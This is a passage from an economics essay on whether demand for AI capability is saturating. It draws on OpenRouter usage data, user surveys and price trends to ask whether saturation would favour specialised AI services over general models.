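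Slow adoption explains part of the difference. In programming, the average frontier version's market share falls from 4.3 percent one to two months after release to 0.5 percent about a year after release. In translation, it rises from 1.6 to 3.0 percent over the same period. Translation customers are still adopting a version at an age when programmers would have left it, and these arrivals and departures offset each other in the average. Versions more than a year old handle 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens.

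Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss of share from each version's peak, which excludes most of the slow start. By this measure, their figures imply that share halves in about 7 weeks in programming, 12 weeks in role-play and just over a year in translation. The method exaggerates the decline, because a version's best week is partly luck. But it removes most of the gap between role-play and programming, so the seven months a role-play model takes to lose half its share seem to reflect slow adoption more than satisfied users.

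Translation remains unusual even when measured from the peak, possibly because its buyers are slow to switch models. Before switching, a firm has to test the new model on its own work and adapt its software. If this costs $2,000, a firm that spends $50,000 a month on programming tokens could recover the money within weeks, while one that spends $50 a month on translation might never recover it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in volume affect how quickly buyers switch, though they didn't test this for translation.

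Habit and saturation are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. The cost of testing a new model keeps a buyer from switching only if the expected improvement is worth less than that cost, which is probably the case when the buyer is already content. New translation customers have no old model to keep, so if they chose among models without regard to capability, that would be good evidence of saturation. But the category data don't distinguish new customers from existing ones.

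The capability scale is also a problem because it combines tests of general knowledge, reasoning, programming and software tool use. A model could move up a full unit without translating any better, so the measured progress of 0.94 a year may overstate progress in translation. Buyers who ignored such a model might still pay for one that translated idioms correctly.

*θ* falls when Zhang and colleagues include the weeks up to October 2026, but a change in what the data cover is a more likely reason than saturation. The new estimates are 0.22 in translation, 0.33 in health and 0.03 in trivia, none of them clearly different from zero. But *θ* also falls from 2.20 to 0.65 in finance and from 3.03 to 1.93 in programming, and all these uses are unlikely to have become saturated at once. The later data list only the fifty largest models in each category, which leaves out most of the weak models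 that buyers rejected.

Zhang and colleagues think part of the decline is real. For the whole marketplace, where they could correct for the shorter lists, *θ* fell from 3.19 (standard error 0.68) before May 2025 to 2.56 (standard error 0.30) afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest that buyers have concentrated on a few similar top models, which would also lower *θ* even if no buyer had enough capability.

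Trivia is the most convincing case of saturation within a use, because its *θ* was already low when the data listed every model, but it accounts for only 0.1 percent of the tokens OpenRouter classifies.

### Choosing a better model and paying for it

A high *θ* doesn't prove that buyers would pay much for extra capability, because satisfied buyers in the 2001 model still chose the better product when prices were equal. How much they would pay depends on the ratio of *θ* to *λ*, the sensitivity of demand to price. A buyer would accept a price *e*^(*θ*/*λ*) times as high for one more unit of capability.

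Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of *λ* is 0.69, which implies that buyers would pay more than fifty times as much. They warn that this estimate is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't include. Other methods give values up to about 2, and at 2 buyers would pay only four times as much. For individual uses, they had to assume that price matters equally to everyone, so their results can't show whether translators would pay less for capability than programmers.

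In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use. They compared models' prices with their total use and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They conclude that demand responds little to price.

The line can't support that conclusion because it doesn't hold quality constant, and the more expensive models are generally better. Suppose a tenfold price increase would cut any model's use by 90 percent. If one model costs ten times as much as another but is good enough that it would get ten times the use at the same price, the two will be used equally. The line between them will be flat even though buyers are quite sensitive to price.

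Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came closer to doing this. Several companies often run the same publicly available model and sell access to it at different prices. Using day-to-day changes in these prices, they found that a 10 percent cut raises a seller's volume by slightly more than 10 percent. Some of that added volume must come from other sellers of the same model, so the whole market probably responds less. They caution that the estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run.

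Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped uses by price and volume. They suggest that translation, legal questions and trivia, which were cheap and had low volumes, may be "solved", with good enough models available at low prices. This agrees with the low *θ* for trivia, but not with the result for legal questions, where a frontier version loses half its customers in 22 weeks. Competition between suppliers can make a use cheap even if its buyers would still like something better.

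Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want role-play or translation mostly use much weaker ones. They conclude that for many uses, the extra capability of frontier models doesn't seem to justify the price. Like Christensen's figures for disk capacity, these findings reflect what people buy at current prices. People who want role-play won't pay today's premium for a frontier model, but they might well use one if it became cheaper.

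Role-players may also choose models for reasons unrelated to capability. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that publicly available models often have fewer content filters, which suits people who write fantasy or adult fiction. A weaker model without filters can be the better product for them. This horizontal difference between products would persist however much the filtered models improved.

### Ordinary chat

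OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so its data leave out people who use ChatGPT or similar apps directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed such users in late 2025 and received 388 responses, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Paying ChatGPT users gave it an average of 3.87 and free users 3.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

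We would expect this if basic chatbots were already good enough. But each of the two ChatGPT groups had only 69 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5 points. Paying users may also set harder tasks and judge the results more strictly. A better model could then be worth a lot to them without raising their satisfaction.

Awan and colleagues asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent:

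| Response | ChatGPT (69 users) | Claude (18 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% | 5.6% |

The Claude sample is too small to be useful, since 44.4 percent is only eight people. More than half of the ChatGPT subscribers said they would give up their plan if its price rose by 25 percent, which implies that many of them value it at less than that higher price. Those who would switch to a competitor may still want a capable model and think they can get one elsewhere. The question was also hypothetical, and people often accept price increases that they say they would refuse.

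Ratings for particular tasks differed more between chatbots than overall satisfaction did. For technical work, users rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a statistically significant difference. For learning and research, the four most popular chatbots all scored between 3.58 and 3.89. Users may therefore notice differences in capability mainly on harder work, which is consistent with the OpenRouter data.

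Even experienced users were not fully satisfied. When Awan and colleagues asked about frustrations, 38 of 170 people mentioned false statements presented as fact, the most common complaint. Someone who needs reliable medical references may not have reached their functional threshold, even if a chatbot writes their emails well.

### Replacing old use or adding new use

If demand were saturating across all uses, new models would mostly take customers from old ones. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of its predecessor dropped sharply and use of rival companies' models hardly changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was quickly used more than comparable models, but none of them lost customers as it grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users without an obvious loss for other models.

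The Claude release shows that buyers will move quickly to a better version, but buyers who were satisfied with the old one would also switch if it took little money or effort. The Gemini 2.0 Flash release is better evidence of unmet demand. However, that model was fast and cheap but not the most capable, so it may have attracted people who had found earlier models too expensive. In the 2001 model, a lower price or a better product can bring in new buyers, but only those attracted by the better product are evidence of demand for capability.

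Fradkin's method has limits too. He compares usage before and after each release, so if a large app joined OpenRouter in the same week, its usage would look like demand created by the release. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first, with caps on usage.

Prices provide evidence over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability and speed fell by 71 percent a year. If buyers had kept buying the same capability and speed, the average price they paid would have fallen about as fast, from $1.00 to $0.29 over a year. It fell only to $0.83, because they spent most of the saving on better models. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a similar finding from a later version of Demirer and colleagues' study. On that study's scale, the median intelligence of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

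As with personal computers in the 1990s, fairly stable prices and rising performance could mean either that buyers have all the performance they need or that their needs keep growing. Some direct evidence suggests that AI buyers' needs are growing.

### Harder tasks

Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to over 50 percent late that year. The average request grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, mainly because programmers began submitting much longer material. According to Zhang and colleagues, requests from coding agents, which are programs that write and test software with little supervision, grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October.

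These figures are consistent with people giving AI larger jobs. A programmer who once wanted one function may now want changes across a whole project, and a model that was good enough for the function may be useless for the project. In that case, the programmer's threshold has risen. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because cheaper tokens also let people send an entire project with every request, even when the task is simple.

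Aubakirova and colleagues argue that many valuable tasks remain unsolved until a new model is good enough to do them, and that customers who wanted those tasks done then stay with that model. They cite early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 40 percent of whom were still active after five months. Later groups left sooner. This fits Hao and Merrill's picture of users waiting for a model to reach their threshold. But early users may have been more committed to begin with, and most of them had also stopped using the model within five months.

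*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures more directly how much work is still beyond AI. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the index is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21 percent.

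Capability still matters a great deal for this kind of work. The best agent produces an acceptable result about twice as often as the next two, but it falls short of a professional on nearly three fifths of the projects. Buyers of those projects have a strong reason to want better AI, even if they are content with current AI for translation or trivia.

The index measures functional thresholds only approximately, because clients may accept less than professional quality. Someone who would pay an animator $2,000 might be happy with a slightly worse video for $20, so an agent could meet the needs of more buyers than its score implies. Clients may also commission more ambitious projects once the current ones become cheap, and an index with a fixed set of projects would not include them.

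## Would saturation favour specialised AI services?

If some uses of AI are close to saturated, as trivia and perhaps translation seem to be, a supplier could serve them with a narrower and cheaper system than a frontier model. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed for other reasons, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that advanced AI may take the form of many bounded services instead of one general agent.

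### What Drexler assumes about buyers

A service in Drexler's sense performs one kind of task, such as translating text or recognising speech. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can grow until it covers almost everything people want done. Other services coordinate the rest and give the user a single interface. Drexler considers such a collection safer than a general agent, because engineers can test each part separately and no part needs open-ended goals.

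The proposal also depends on what people want to buy. Drexler assumes they value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and care about the scope, quality and reliability of a service and the time, money and effort it takes to get it. He also assumes no single service needs every competency, and he finds it hard to see what anyone would gain by combining them all in one agent. He still expects people to build general agents unless someone prevents it, partly because so many want it done.

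None of this requires saturation. Drexler's translation service could be far better than any human translator, and he thinks knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would improve it. His services perform narrow tasks but can draw on very broad knowledge. This creates an economic difficulty, because a firm that has trained such a translator has already paid for much of a general system and will want to sell that system for other uses too.

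### When one product beats two

*Specialist versus Generalist Positioning* (Adner, Ruiz-Aliseda and Zemsky, 2016) models a similar choice. The market has two segments of equal size. A buyer will pay up to *a* × √*d* for a product of quality *d*, where *a* is the segment's taste for quality, so the marginal utility of quality diminishes. The ratio of the segments' tastes, *h*, measures how much they differ. Each firm decides whether to enter with one product of one quality, and the entrants then compete on price in each segment separately.

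A firm can raise quality by spending more on each unit, as with leather seats in a car, or by making a largely one-off investment, as with self-driving software. In the simpler of the model's two technologies, all quality comes from spending on each unit, so a product of quality *d* costs *d* to make. In the scalable technology, a share *f* of the quality comes from fixed investment, so each unit costs (1 − *f*) × *d* and the firm also pays a fixed cost of *f* × *K* × *d*. *K* is large enough that the fixed investment pays off only if the firm sells to both segments.

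Without the scalable technology, specialists always win. A "cost leader" sells a cheap, basic product to the undemanding segment, and a "differentiator" sells a better one to the demanding segment. A firm that tries to serve both segments with something in between loses both. The strategy scholar Michael Porter called this being "stuck in the middle".

The scalable technology can reverse this. Suppose, as an illustration, that each segment has a million buyers, that their tastes are 1 and 2, that *K* is 1.6 million and that *f* is 0.8. Each firm chooses its best quality:

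| | Cost leader | Differentiator | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cost per unit | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Fixed cost | 0 | 0 | 1.02 million |
| Most an undemanding buyer will pay | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Most a demanding buyer will pay | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.79 |

The two specialists together create gains of 1.25 million, measured as what their own buyers would pay minus what the products cost to make. The generalist creates gains of 1.34 million. Its product suits neither group perfectly, but is so cheap to make that the generalist can outcompete both specialists.

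The specialists can't survive if *f* exceeds

(*h* − 1)² / ((*h*² + 1) × (2 − *K*/*m*)),

where *m* is the number of buyers in each segment. A separate and lower threshold determines whether a generalist that is already in the market can keep specialists out. With *K*/*m* at 1.6, the formulas give these values:

| Ratio of tastes, *h* | A generalist can hold the market if *f* is at least | Specialists can't survive if *f* is above |
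|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.56 | they always can |
| 4 | it never can | they always can |

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on who is expected to enter. A generalist considering entry counts its fixed investment as a cost. Once it has spent the money, it will accept any price above its cost per unit, and specialists can't make a profit against it. In this range society would be better off with the two specialists, although the generalist earns more than they would combined because it has no competition.

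If *f* is high and buyers are fairly similar, the generalist's product is even better than the differentiator's. Adner and colleagues give the example of Barnes & Noble's book superstores, which had a wider selection than the independent bookshops that used to serve the most demanding readers.

The threshold also depends on the relative size of the segments. In the example with tastes of 1 and 2, the generalist displaces the specialists once *f* passes 0.50 if demanding buyers make up half the market. If they make up three quarters, the threshold falls to 0.29, because the generalist can spread an expensive investment over more people who value it.

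### What saturation changes in this model

Applying these results to AI requires some inference. Training a model is a fixed investment and running it is a cost per unit, so *f* is probably high. It is lower for models that use a lot of computation for each answer. Adner and colleagues offer a warning from online university courses. Good courses turned out to need moderators and teaching assistants, whose cost grows with the number of students, although enthusiasts had expected the courses to be highly scalable.

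Saturation in an undemanding use lowers that segment's taste for further quality. Suppose *f* stays at 0.8 and the demanding segment's taste stays at 2. When the other segment's taste is 1, only the generalist survives. If it falls to 0.67, *h* is 3 and either outcome is possible. If it falls to 0.5, *h* is 4 and only specialists can survive. But if both segments' tastes fall in proportion, *h* doesn't change and the generalist stays. On this reasoning, saturation helps specialists when it affects only some uses, which is roughly what the OpenRouter data suggest.

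But two features of AI work against the specialists. Much of the demand comes from programmers, who care a great deal about capability. A developer that has already trained a model for programmers can also sell it to translators for little more than it costs to run. This threat is weaker than in the 2016 model because frontier versions lose their customers quickly. The developer soon has to invest again, and can then reconsider whether translators are worth serving.

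Saturation alone gives buyers no reason to prefer a specialised service. Suppose a hospital group needs a million letters summarised each month, and both a general model and a tuned one do this well enough. If each charges 1 cent per letter, the group gains nothing by choosing the tuned model, even if its summaries are better. If the tuned model charges 0.7 cents, the group saves $3,000 a month and would recover a $20,000 tuning cost in about seven months. A clinic with a thousand letters a month would save only $3, too little to justify paying for the tuning on its own, although a supplier might spread the cost among many clinics.

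The tuned model could also win at the same price on a second attribute, such as speed, privacy or reliability. Hospitals, for example, may not want letters about patients to leave the building, but they could keep them there by running a general model on their own computers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

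Reliability may be a stronger advantage. A service that handles only medical letters can have a fixed set of checks for drug names and doses, and its supplier can test it on thousands of similar letters. Drexler expects this kind of benefit from bounded services. But the checks can be separate from the model, so the supplier could use them with a general model too.

### General systems as invaders

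A general AI system resembles the balanced product in Adner's 2002 model, which served the specialised segment better than the specialised product served the balanced one. Better reasoning and broader knowledge probably help a general system translate, but tuning a model to translate legal contracts does little to help it fix software.

Suppose a year of general progress makes a general model 10 percent better overall and 6 percent better at translation, while a year of narrow progress makes a translation model 10 percent better at translation and 1 percent better at everything else. The translation model's lead in translation grows, but buyers who already have good enough translation don't pay for a larger lead. To compete for them, the general model only has to reach their functional threshold and match the translation model's price. The translation model gets only slightly closer to serving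 someone who wants a whole software project done.

Saturation can therefore help the general system, because it removes the reward for being the best at a narrow task, which is often what a specialised supplier offers. Where a narrow use isn't saturated, a tuned model with a real lead in quality is safer from this kind of invasion.

This argument could fail in at least two ways. Specialised progress could be so much cheaper than general progress that the narrow model always has the lower price. Or general training could fail to carry over to a task, for example because the relevant records are confidential and no general developer has them.

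The most direct test would be to give a tuned and a general model the same task and compare both quality and cost. Market shares are a rougher guide. In the first half of 2024, about 27 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that Zhang and colleagues could not match to benchmark records, mostly small models and versions that members of the public had tuned. Since then the figure has been between 3 and 19 percent. The fall could mean that general models are replacing tuned ones, but better benchmark coverage would also shrink the unmatched group, and the data leave out tuned models that companies run on their own servers.

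### Small models inside larger systems

A job can be far from saturated even when many of its steps are saturated. To fix a bug, an AI agent has to find the cause, which may be difficult, but it also has to search files, run tests and pass results to other software in the right format. A much cheaper model may do these routine steps just as well.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends making small models the default in most agent systems and saving large ones for hard cases, such as complex reasoning or judgments that affect safety. It argues that the coordination of tools and data, rather than the model's knowledge, usually limits these systems. Belcak and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that "small language models are the future of agentic AI", a line that *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) quotes with approval. The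 latter paper adds that small models respond faster and are easier to run on people's own devices, which are the second attributes that should matter once buyers have enough capability.

The evidence on performance is less clear. The environment-scaling study tested its training method only on models with about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it doesn't show how much performance a buyer loses by not using a larger one. *EffGen* (2026) describes software meant to make small models competitive as agents. It cites a 2024 comparison in which open models did worse than commercial ones on agent tasks, mainly because they were worse at following instructions and planning several steps ahead. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

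Small differences in reliability also compound over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and every one must succeed, a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time on each step completes 82 percent of jobs, while one that succeeds 97 percent of the time completes 54 percent. Someone testing a single step might reasonably conclude that both models were good enough and miss the large difference in finished jobs, which are what the customer pays for. The steps of an agent's job are therefore saturated less often than they seem, unless the system can detect its errors and try again.

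Small models aren't necessarily specialised either. *EffGen* tests its software on Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, all general-purpose models. If such models took over the routine steps, the shift would favour cheap general models, and it would still be unclear whether tuning them for a task was worth the expense.

### When routing pays

A router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A simple router tries the cheap model first and passes the request on if a check finds the answer inadequate. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per request and gets 80 percent of requests right, the expensive model costs 20 cents, and the check catches three quarters of the cheap model's failures. Then 15 percent of requests go to the expensive model, and another 5 percent get a wrong answer that the check misses. The average cost per request is 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 cents, which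 is 16 cents less than using the expensive model for every request.

If the expensive model would have answered everything correctly, the router is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer costs the buyer less than 16/0.05 = 320 cents, or $3.20. That condition probably holds for film recommendations but not for legal advice.

If both models become 13 times cheaper, the router still cuts the bill by 80 percent, but it saves only 1.2 cents per request and is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than about 25 cents. Cheaper AI reduces the saving from routing while mistakes cost as much as before, so many buyers who use a router today might then do better to send everything to the more capable model.

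This works against small and specialised models only if people keep making the same requests. So far, people have given AI larger jobs as prices have fallen. If a request grows to 13 times its old length, the saving per request returns to 16 cents, which restores the reason to use a router.

### A moving price target

The factor of 13 comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of difficult science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

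The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first becomes available, at 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. The slower rate is probably more relevant to buyers in a saturated use, because they are content with performance that has been available for some time. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for OpenRouter amounts to about 3.4-fold a year.

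All these rates are high enough to threaten a specialised service whose main advantage is price. The table applies three of them to the hospital example, in which the tuned model starts 30 percent cheaper and saves $3,000 a month. The second column assumes the tuned model's price stays fixed. The last two columns assume it falls as fast as the general model's price and the number of letters doesn't change.

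| Yearly fall in price | General model matches the tuned one after | Total saving, however long the hospitals use it | Time to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.7 months | $14,000 | never |
| 4.7-fold | 2.8 months | $23,300 | 15 months |
| 3.4-fold | 3.5 months | $29,100 | 11 months |

At constant prices, the hospitals would recover the cost of tuning in seven months. If prices fell 13-fold each year, they would never recover it, because the tuned model would stay 30 percent cheaper but the bill would soon be too small for that saving to matter. A specialised service would then need rapidly growing volume, very cheap tuning or an advantage other than price.

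Benchmark prices may exaggerate what buyers save. A hospital also pays staff to check the summaries, and their wages don't fall 13-fold a year as benchmark prices do. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies have been running at a loss, so investors may be subsidising part of the decline. If so, prices could fall more slowly or rise when the subsidy ends, and tuned models that are cheaper to run would become more attractive.

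### Cheap tiers and specialised applications

OpenAI made both the expensive and the cheap model in Epoch AI's example. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that this is one reason open models threaten the leading developers less than it appears. The frontier companies keep producing better models and lowering the cost of any given level of performance.

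In the 2016 model, a cheap tier such as GPT-5.6 Luna would count as a specialist, because the model's cost leader is a basic product for people who care little about quality, whatever they use it for. Luna isn't a specialised service in the sense used here, since OpenAI didn't build it for a bounded kind of task. A prediction that specialists will win undemanding buyers could therefore come true without benefiting task-specific services.

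Cheap tiers also blur the model's main distinction. Adner and colleagues allow each firm only one product and leave firms with several products for later work. An AI developer can use much of the same research and data for a frontier model and a cheap one, and offer each group of buyers a suitable quality, which makes up for the generalist's main weakness. A cheap tier also lets the developer attract translators without cutting the price of the frontier model. Developers usually charge every buyer the same price per token for a model, so they can't easily charge translators less than programmers, but with two tiers most translators will choose the cheap one.

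Specialised services may do better as applications that run on general models. A coding agent is a specialised service if its developer built it for programming, even if the underlying model can also write poems. According to Zhang and colleagues, coding agents and general-purpose agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter by 2026. They also found that a model version loses share within the applications that use it, rather than because those applications lose customers to others. Developers seem to keep their applications and replace the model. At least in this market, an application can outlast the model it started with, which gives specialised suppliers a place even if all the underlying models are general.

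*Specializing in Generality* describes when such a division of labour is likely. A firm tends to develop a general resource and sell it to others if it has no specialised business of its own and if buyers are spread fairly evenly across many markets. Data on American laser firms from 1993 to 2001 supported this. AI developers meet these conditions only partly. Demand on OpenRouter is concentrated in programming, which gives developers a reason to tailor models to that use. They also sell their own applications, so they may compete with the companies that buy their models.

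### Do people want one agent?

A buyer might still prefer a single agent to avoid the trouble of using several services. For example, a report might need research, translation, data analysis, charts and editing. Suppose that using a specialised service for each part costs $5 less in total than using one general agent, but a worker has to pass the work between services four times. If each handover takes three minutes and the worker's time costs $40 an hour, the handovers cost $8, and the general agent is the better buy. At $20 an hour they would cost $4, and the specialised services would be slightly cheaper.

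As AI gets cheaper, the $5 shrinks but the $8 doesn't. The general agent should therefore become more competitive, even if every part of the report is saturated and specialised services charge less for each part. A general agent may also do better work because it remembers why the client wanted the report.

Drexler reasonably answers that a coordinating service could handle the handovers automatically. The buyer would then deal with one interface and might never know how many services were behind it. Developers already combine models like this to some extent. Aubakirova and colleagues report that developers increasingly use several models side by side, and that models with publicly available weights handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Most of those models are also general, though, so this is stronger evidence that buyers aren't loyal to one system than that they want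 narrow ones.

If coordination works well, demand won't determine whether AI takes the form of Drexler's services or a general agent. Someone who wants a report has no reason to care whether one system or twenty wrote it, if the quality, price and effort are the same. The choice would then depend on which design is cheaper to build and on whether regulators or developers insist on the one that's easier to test.

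Some buyers may want an agent for its own sake. An investor might want one to grow their money without having to choose its tasks or supervise its work. Drexler acknowledges that people may well build such money-maximising agents and says they raise particularly difficult problems. Demand for them is also unlikely to saturate, because a slightly better trader can keep taking money from competing traders, whereas a slightly better translation of a menu is worth almost nothing.
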